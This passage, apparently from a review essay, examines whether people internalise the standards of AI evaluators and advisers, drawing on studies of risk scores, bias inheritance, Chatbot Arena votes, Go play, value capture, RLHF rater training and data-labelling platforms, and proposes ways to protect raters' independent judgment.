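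*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) comes closest to showing how a score affects the quality of such judgments. In a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, teams of social workers could consult a similar score for only some families. They were free to ignore it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it. Hospital records provided a measure of harm that didn't depend on the score or the teams' opinions. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

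The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so obeying the score does not explain this result. Their notes suggest that seeing the score led them to look for things it left out, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have worked less well. However, their trial differs from Allegheny County in several ways. The teams knew what kind of information went into the score, chose whether to look at the score and discussed each family as a group. The trial compared having this tool with having none, so we can't tell which of those conditions kept the teams' judgment independent.

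## Do people take over the evaluator's standard as their own?

Kawakami and colleagues observed child-welfare screeners who sometimes accepted a risk score against their own judgment. The screeners could often predict the score before running the tool, and they believed they disagreed with it less than they used to. Only the perceived drop in disagreement might mean that their own standard had changed.

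Compliance is accepting a score while privately disagreeing with it. A screener who merely complies goes back to her own judgment once nobody counts her overrides. Predicting the score is a skill she can have while thinking the tool is wrong. Internalisation means that her own standard shifts toward the tool's and stays there when no score is at stake. All three can lead to the same decision about a family, so researchers can't use records of decisions to tell them apart.

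Researchers can distinguish adopting an evaluator's standard from merely complying with it by collecting judgments that nobody scores. Suppose a site's moderators judge 100 polite comments that mention being gay, which the site's filter tends to mark as rude. Before they start working with the filter, they call 10 of the comments rude. Some months after the site begins using the filter to score their work, they call 40 of 100 such comments rude on the job, but only 30 in a private, unscored session. A month after the site removes the filter, they call 25 rude. A control group that never worked with the filter goes from 10 to 13 and stays there.

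The difference of 10 between the scored and private judgments is compliance. The private judgments rose by 20, but the control group's rose by 3, so the filter accounts for 17. After the filter is removed, 25 − 10 − 3 = 12 of those 17 remain, which is the best estimate of internalisation. To measure skill, the researchers would ask the moderators to predict the filter's output for each comment, separately from asking for their own judgment.

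The experiments closest to this test each include only some of these steps. Most also use AI systems that give people answers or advice, whereas a learned evaluator scores what people do.

### Picking up a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

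The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If labels have nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them are "sad", a model makes the fewest mistakes by always answering "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, it always answered "sad". A network trained on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias reproduced the bias without exaggerating it.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. On their own, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. They switched in 33% of the trials where the network disagreed. Their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer in that trial, also shifted. The share of "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50, roughly three quarters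 of the way from their starting point to the network's rate.

People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no detectable drift. But those humans were less biased than the network, at about 55%, so there was less bias to pick up. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels for two more groups of 50. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person went from 50.5% to 55.3%, and people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI went from 49.0% to 54.6%. The network's stronger bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI both seem to have contributed.

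This is a feedback loop in which the model amplifies people's slight bias and passes it on to other people. Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once, without training a new network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. People also corrected themselves when left alone. In the first group, most of the bias came from the first quarter of the trials.

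An accurate machine can improve people's judgment in the same way. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a biased one that overestimated by 25 points on average, and a noisy one. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their overestimates rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. They again answered before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they weren't copying it.

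Compliance doesn't explain these shifts well, since nobody rewarded people for agreeing with the machine. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from the machine can be rational for people who believe it is better at the task than they are. But the machine was still present when people gave these answers, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

Their third task did measure judgments after exposure. In it, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. The share of white men among this group's choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while the share in a control group that saw abstract patterns went from 28.4% to 27.3%. But participants chose again immediately after seeing the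 pictures, and they may have taken the pictures as evidence of what financial managers look like without changing their own standard.

People were poor judges of what had influenced them. In the dots task, they thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had influenced them about equally. The child-welfare screener who said the score had never changed their recommendation apparently misjudged its influence too. Asking people whether an evaluator has changed their standard is therefore not enough to establish whether it has.

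### After the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after it stops advising them. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. They knew the rule for diagnosing it. For half of them, samples with more dark cells were positive, and for the other half, samples with more light cells were. The AI's advice was correct except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples.

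| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 199 people: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 199 people: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 197 people: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 197 people: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

In the experiment with 199 people, a little under half of the AI's effect remained after the AI was removed. In the experiment with 197 people, nearly all of it remained, and the small fall in errors from 37% to 33% could be chance. About 81% of people in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. Doing the task correctly on their own first didn't protect people either, since their errors rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was introduced.

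Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking carefully while the AI was helping and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new criterion from it. If they only needed time, their errors should have fallen as they worked alone, but in the experiment with 197 people, errors did not detectably fall during the second phase.

Vicente and Matute also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule doesn't cover. People who had worked with the AI classified 74% of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 53% for people who had not. Carelessness alone would have produced random answers, so this result suggests that people had learned a criterion.

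Even so, people took both phases in one sitting, and some may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. The effect also varies. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task with 175 students. Those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the critical samples with the AI's help and 19% afterwards without it. Those who had read that 20% of its advice was wrong misclassified 13% and then 7%. The difference between the groups was no longer significant once they worked without the AI.

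The uninformed students guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' guesses. They still followed its bad advice more often, so the warning probably worked by making people check rather than by telling them something they couldn't have found out. In a later experiment, people who had read a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without an AI.

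It is uncertain how far these findings apply to learned evaluators. An adviser shows people its answer to the question they are working on, so they can easily pick up its bias. A filter that only rejects comments gives its users much less to learn from, and the freelancers in Rahman's study never worked out their platform's rule. But an evaluator can affect someone's pay for years, which gives people a stronger reason to adapt than a few hundred trials do. That pressure might lead them to internalise the evaluator's standard, or to comply while resenting the evaluator and keeping their own standard.

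Some field evidence suggests that people can absorb a model's criteria without anyone explaining them. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. If so, people who learn to predict a model can come to adopt its criteria as their own. But baseball umpires, whose calls a machine does overrule, shifted their strike zone after a correction, and this had no detectable effect on their next game.

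### Standards that move without an evaluator

People's judgments also change when no machine is scoring or advising them, so the test needs a control group. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper, which was the same in both rounds.

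The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. There is clearer evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent. The agreement between a researcher's two ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident the change was real. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change.

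The researchers never saw a model's ratings, so none of this is drift toward an evaluator's standard. The small rise could come from familiarity with the questionnaire, although when 24 other people rated seven unchanged ideas twice, their ratings rose by only 0.13 on average, which could easily be chance. The rise could also come from contrast, because the researchers rated the human idea well above the AI-generated ones, and reading a dozen weaker ideas may have made it look better. Everybody saw AI-generated ideas, so the study can't test this.

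Even this uncertain drift can mislead people who judge an AI system by human ratings. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language model to the researchers' first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. Subtracting each researcher's change in rating for the repeated idea turns that gain into a loss of 0.16, though this estimate is also uncertain enough that a modest improvement remains possible.

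If the true shift were 0.44 points and people's ratings varied as much as these researchers' did, a proper test of internalisation would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. With a control group, it would need about 400 people in each group.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a far larger dataset of 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them,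 from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

Voters did not get worse at telling the models apart. In 2024, when they chose one of the two answers, they picked the stronger model's as often at the end as at the start. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

where q_a and q_b are the quality she sees in each answer and r is the lowest quality she will accept. More rejections could mean that r has risen or that she looks harder and sees more flaws, and the votes can't distinguish these. In the terms of signal detection theory, the criterion moved and sensitivity stayed about the same.

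The share of rejections rose by 1.90 points a month among voters who returned over at least a month, so the change wasn't just due to different people voting. Among newcomers' first votes, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Practice on the site can't explain this, although later newcomers may have been different kinds of people. Harder prompts could also lead to more rejections, but the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts.

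Higher expectations are the most natural explanation. Models on the site improved, and the average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average one from May 2023. People who are used to better answers may find the old ones unacceptable. Chen and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they had no record of which AI systems voters used elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so any such effect must build up slowly.

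No model was judging these voters, so this isn't internalisation of an evaluator's standard either, though it could easily be mistaken for it. Suppose a company had started checking its raters with an AI in January 2024 and compared their rejection rates in January and July. If the raters resembled Arena's voters, the company would have found a rise of about 11 points even if the check had done nothing. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift in one model's results by subtracting the drift in votes on other unchanged models. A company could similarly give a fixed set of answers to raters who have no AI check, and subtract the drift in their ratings.

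### When the machine's standard is better

Sometimes moving toward a machine's standard is just learning. The board game Go is the best example, because its rules determine who wins and computer programs now play it much better than people. After losing to the program AlphaGo in 2016, the former world champion Lee Sedol said he wondered whether the moves he had known were the right ones.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little from 1950 until superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017, then rose sharply.

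Players also began to depart from all recorded sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before the programs appeared, a new move reduced the player's chance of winning by an average of 0.61 percentage points more than a familiar move did. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

The players had evidently learned something they could apply without the programs, although memorising the programs' moves could explain some of the improvement. The 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves made immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's line, and moves from the 21st to the 50th, by which point almost every game is in a position nobody has seen before.

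The study judged moves with KataGo, which resembles the programs that players studied with. This would be a serious problem for essays, where high scores from a model that trained the writers may only show that they learned what it scores highly. In Go, the programs' standard has independent support because they beat the best humans under undisputed rules. A program's best move may still be hard for a human to follow up, so the index may overstate how much stronger the players became. The study also has no comparison group without access to the programs, though the timing makes another cause unlikely.

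### Value capture

A person can also lose something by adopting a standard simpler than her own. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes someone with rich, subtle or still-forming values who enters a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of them. Value capture happens when that version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says "the simplified version takes over".

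One of Nguyen's examples comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to become. Afterwards, most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Some were responding sensibly to employers who cared about rank, which is compliance in the sense used here. Nguyen thinks many had come to care about the ranking itself.

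People can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone can count her steps to get fitter, ask after a few months whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. She is still judging her health by her own standard. Nguyen contrasts this with "application capture", in which people describe their values as they always did but rely on a metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. A commenter might check the toxicity score to find out whether she has been courteous, but an interview about her values would not reveal this change because she would still sincerely say that she cares about courtesy.

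Nguyen's main argument against value capture is that people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to flourish when he looked for elegant climbs instead and tried to do them with control. An institution can't adjust its metric to each person in this way, because many people have to be able to apply it identically.

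One objection is that people lose nothing by adopting a better standard. A moderator who learns from a filter that a phrase she thought harmless is a slur has moved toward the filter's standard and become a better moderator. Nguyen accepts much of this. He says that value capture isn't always wrong, that people often choose it, and that most values come from other people. A friend taught him to love jazz, but he then developed his own tastes. He worries about people adopting a standard exactly as it is and never adjusting it.

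The Go players don't fit that description, because they still aimed to win and used what they had learned to find moves that neither they nor the program had played before. A player who had loved the game for its beauty and now cared only about the program's win rates would be a better candidate for value capture, even if she won more often.

Opacity adds to the problem because a writer who can't see a filter's criteria doesn't know what they leave out. A walker, by contrast, knows that a step counter ignores swimming and can allow for it. The writer may also guess the criteria wrongly, as many people do, and then the standard she internalises is neither her old one nor the filter's. For example, she might come to believe that good writing is "analytical" because she wrongly thinks machines prefer it.

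To tell whether a person is learning from an evaluator or being captured by it, researchers could compare examples where she was wrong and the evaluator is right with examples where she was right and the evaluator is wrong. If she is learning, she should change her mind mainly about the first set, but if she is adopting the evaluator's standard wholesale, she will change her mind about both. Many of Vicente and Matute's participants did the latter when they copied errors they could easily have spotted.

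Researchers could also check whether qualities that the evaluator ignores still affect a moderator's judgments. They could use Zhang and colleagues' method, which infers each quality's weight from the ratings. If the moderator says that context matters but her unscored decisions no longer depend on it, that is evidence of application capture. Finally, researchers could show her a clear mistake by the evaluator and see whether she revises her standard or defends the mistake.

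Judgments of rudeness can't be checked against a result such as winning a game, so someone has to decide which are right without consulting the filter. Moderators who have never used it could do this, preferably with the people the comments address. If months of using the filter had led people to find the words "I am gay" rude even in private, comparing their judgments with the moderators' would reveal the shift. To settle who was right, both groups would also have to give reasons that don't refer to the filter.

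## Can adaptation by raters and users improve oversight?

Developers train many AI systems on people's choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers from a language model, or two short clips of a robot at work, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a learned evaluator that scores answers or clips, and then trains the AI system to score highly on it. If raters adapt in a way that makes their choices more informative, the reward model should come closer to what people want, but if they only learn to agree with the reward model, it will look more accurate without being any better.

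The developer sees what a rater picks but not how much she values each option, so the training has to assume how one leads to the other. The usual assumption is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))),

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards within A and B. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice, and a one-point advantage gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option. Training then looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

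How the formula measures the value of an option matters little for single answers but a lot for a series of actions, because a rater may care about where the actions lead as well as what they have earned so far. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

### Fitting the raters to the formula

In the game, a van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. Suppose the van is five moves from the goal and a rater compares two three-move paths. One heads straight for the goal and scores −3. The other drives away from it, picks up a coin on the third move and scores −2, but ends eight moves from the goal.

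A path's partial return is the total earned within it, and is one point higher for the coin path. A path's regret is how many points it gives up compared with the best possible play. After the direct path, the van can still finish with −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 points, the most possible from the start, so the regret is 0. After the coin path, it can finish with at most −2 − 8 + 50 = 40, so the regret is 5. The formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose the coin path if it uses partial return, but that more than 99% will choose the direct path if it uses regret.

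A rater who chooses the direct path because it leads to the goal will mislead an algorithm that assumes she chose by partial return. Both paths have three moves, so the simplest explanation of her choice under that assumption is that coins are bad.

One solution is to use a better formula, as the manipulation-robust rule in Kenya does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the formula and changed how people choose. They first taught everyone how the game awards points. They then tried three methods, each aimed at either partial return or regret, and measured how often people chose the path that scored better on the target.

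| Method and target | People per group | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity, partial return | 39–42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity, regret | 42–43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training then a new game, partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training then a new game, regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
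| Rewording, partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording, regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers worked even though nobody told them to use the numbers. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who knew the true rewards wouldn't need raters. Training raters and rewording the question are more practical. The trained groups learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised with feedback. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

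Training people to use regret had no effect on their choices in a new game with a spaceship and different points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. They did report more trouble focusing than people trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a 7-point scale). There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already chose the lower-regret path 72.9% of the time.

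These groups are very small. The significance tests treated each choice as independent evidence, although ten people made about 50 choices each, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also excluded 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. And the trained raters weren't really reporting a preference any more, because they were asked which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score".

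### Does conformity hide the formula's faults?

When raters' choices don't fit a formula, the mismatch suggests that the formula may be wrong. In all four comparisons, the control group's choices fitted regret better than partial return. A developer who had trained every rater to use partial return would have seen a good fit and had little reason to look for a better formula. In the original game, many of the choices made by raters trained on partial return were probably compliance rather than agreement. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, these raters averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Those trained on regret averaged 6.3 on the corresponding question.

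Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can reply that they tried to change how people express their values, not the values themselves, and that they could check the result. Because they had set the true rewards, they could have a computer learn rewards from each group's choices, drive to maximize them, and then score its driving by the true ones. Conformity usually improved the driving. Even the regret training that had no detectable effect on choices in the new game led to better driving.

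In the same test, raters trained on partial return in the original game made choices that fitted the formula much better than the control group's, yet the algorithm often learned poor rewards from them. Most comparisons were between paths of equal length. If every move earned an extra point, both totals would rise equally, so these choices can't show whether a move adds or subtracts points. If the learned rewards add points for each move, the van can score more by driving on than by finishing. The driving improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early. Without the true rewards to check against, they would have seen only that the raters' choices fitted the formula better.

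No such check exists for helpfulness or rudeness, because nobody has a list of the true rewards. A developer can still test a training method on games, but the regret training shows that the method may not carry over. The developer can also leave some raters untrained and check where they disagree with the trained raters. This preserves the warning sign, but it doesn't settle which group is right.

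Asking raters what they value is a limited way to learn what their ratings reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The length of an answer, its formatting and whether it contained a refusal were related to ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the seven qualities, though the survey had asked about none of these features. Specific comments were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings. A developer could therefore use complaints about length to check part of a reward model, but would learn little from a general statement that accuracy matters.

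### When people know they are training an AI

Raters may also change their choices without encouragement, just because they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything, so a responder who cared only about the money in that round would accept any offer.

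In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. About half believed that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and this group rejected unfair offers, those of $3 or less, more often than the control group did. In the second experiment, people training an AI that only others would meet rejected unfair offers about as often as people training one they would meet themselves. However, rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, because players received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

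The change also lasted beyond the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again behaved more fairly when training an AI. Participants could then play again, knowing that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI continued to play more fairly, which the researchers interpret as a habit. Such persistence is part of the test for internalisation, but people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers, and one more session is little evidence of how they would behave over the following months.

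It is also unclear what people were trying to do. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask about motives, and one of them, Wouter Kool, said that participants "could just be taking the easy way out". A later study supports the view that people react quickly rather than calculate. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals. They rejected low offers, even though accepting would have earned them more, both directly and by teaching the AI to accept low offers from them.

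Whether this improves the data depends on what the developer wants from it. The data is a misleading record of how people ordinarily bargain, but it may be a better guide than their ordinary behaviour to how they think an AI should behave. However, not everybody who trains an AI wants it to be fair. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft had to close its account within 16 hours.

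### Raters who have scores of their own

Players in the ultimatum game could reject an offer without being marked wrong, but data workers, who label images and text for AI companies, often don't have that freedom. The evidence in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) includes 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers on three platforms in Venezuela or at an outsourcing company in Argentina.

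The platforms' algorithms check whether a worker labels the same item consistently and whether her labels match known answers. Interviews and earlier observations of another platform indicate that they also compare her with other workers and treat the most common answer as correct. Workers with low scores can lose a task, their account and any pay they haven't yet withdrawn. One man said a platform banned him even though his accuracy was high, and that he never found out why.

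These scores can penalise workers for using the knowledge that a client most needs. One worker who labelled hate speech said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. He expected the client to mark his work as wrong if he disagreed. If he labels the sentence harmless, the dataset will match the client's definition, and the client will never learn that someone who understood the sentence better disagreed.

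Workers also help each other keep their scores up by writing guides in Spanish that translate the instructions, give examples and explain how to avoid a ban. Many of them read little English, so a good translation probably improves their labels. But Miceli and Posada found that many groups also use guides to keep members' answers close to the majority's, which can make the labels worse.

For example, suppose five workers each label 80% of comments correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority's label is then correct about 94% of the time. If all five instead follow the same guide, which gives the right label for 80% of comments, they always agree, but the majority is correct only 80% of the time. A client who judged quality by agreement would think the labels had improved.

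Workers' Facebook and WhatsApp groups are good at finding faults. Members warn each other about tasks with bugs that mark correct answers as mistakes. This protects their scores, but the client who could fix the bug doesn't hear about it. Miceli and Posada found many of their interviewees through such groups, so workers outside these groups may share less.

### Learning from a model's patterns

Some adaptation is meant to make people better judges. A model may have found patterns that people miss, and people who learn those patterns could apply them without the model's help. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this with 800 real reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple model correctly classified 86% of the reviews in a test set.

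In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 reviews each without help. Some had first read guidelines drawn from research on such models. Others had worked through ten examples, judging each review before seeing the answer and the words the model weighted most heavily. Some had done both, and a control group had no tutorial. Accuracy reached only about 60% after the tutorials. Every kind of tutorial led to higher accuracy than in the control group, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples. Another 480 people took a tutorial combining guidelines and examples, then judged reviews with different kinds of live help. Their accuracy exceeded 70% when colours showed which words the model associated with fake and real reviews. Adding the model's prediction did not significantly improve accuracy further.

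Interviews with 16 other people help explain why the tutorials helped so little. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven only memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the model had picked those words. "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review because people who never stayed at a hotel tend to name the city instead of describing a particular place. Someone who understands this could apply the idea to hotels in Rome, whereas memorising "Chicago" helps only with this dataset and will lead people to wrongly suspect honest guests who mention the city.

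People's opinions of the tutorials were again a poor guide to how much the tutorials helped. About 90% of those who had both the guidelines and the examples found the tutorial useful, the highest share for any kind of tutorial, but they were not significantly more accurate than the other participants.

Later training has worked better when people learned from correct answers or from an expert. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those told immediately whether they were right became more accurate and better at knowing when they might be wrong. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Newer models may write differently, so these skills could quickly become outdated.

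*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) gives a similar result for images. US government analysts judged whether images were real before and after a 30-minute session with an expert. Their accuracy started at 72% and rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from analysts mistaking fewer real images for fakes. Some of it could therefore be a change of criterion, because people who are too suspicious become more accurate just by calling fewer images fake.

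*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) proposes using an AI-text detector as the teacher, since it gives specific evidence for each verdict. A detector would be cheaper than an expert, but learners could also pick up its mistakes. Detectors often disagree about the same text, so a student's idea of what AI writing looks like might depend on which one she learned from. Including texts of known origin would let her find out when the detector is wrong.

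### Protecting independent judgment

A simple safeguard is to record a person's judgment before she sees the evaluator's score. This stops her from copying the score in that case, but it doesn't stop her standard from drifting over many cases. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, even people's first answers moved toward the biased network's. Recording those first answers revealed the drift, which final decisions alone would not have shown.

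Unscored samples can show whether a shift remains once the evaluator is gone. Vicente and Matute's experiment is a model for this, with 199 people, about half of whom never worked with the biased AI. They calculated that groups of this size gave them an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so a company wouldn't need thousands of raters to run a similar test. But the raters would have to believe that nobody was scoring the sample. Data workers who know that platforms check them against known answers have good reason to doubt this, and might keep giving the answers they think the platform wants.

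Researchers already use outside raters to check human labels. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own answers, a separate and more expert team labelled 210 randomly chosen examples. The main raters' labels matched the experts' 91% of the time on average. This suggests that the main raters understood the guidelines, but it is weaker evidence that the guidelines were right, because the experts had trained on them too. At least some outside raters should work without an evaluator's scores or guidelines so that they can find faults in its standard.

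It also matters who can remove a rater. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team recruited 46 graders, handled all contact with them and checked their work. The team could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the two measures the study compared. It excluded one further grader, and the researchers repeated the analysis with that person's 14 reviews included, which changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Other projects could easily copy this check. But the team could still exclude graders for low agreement with other graders, so the arrangement protects people who disagree with the evaluator better than people who disagree with their colleagues.

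Finally, raters need a way to report flaws. Only one of the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied had room for comments on the AI outputs that workers assessed. A worker on another platform said that asking anything in the official chat could lead to a ban. The child-welfare staff who reported mistaken scores found that a form is not enough if nobody acts on the reports.

Some companies already collect text that could reveal flaws. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that asked raters to justify 28% of their choices in writing. Auditors used the justifications to find careless raters, and the project removed more than 350 people for failing various quality checks. The auditors could also look for reasons that the guidelines missed, such as a worker's explanation of why a sentence is hateful. A platform could leave disputed items out of a worker's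 score until an outside rater has reviewed them, so that reporting a mistake doesn't put her pay at risk.
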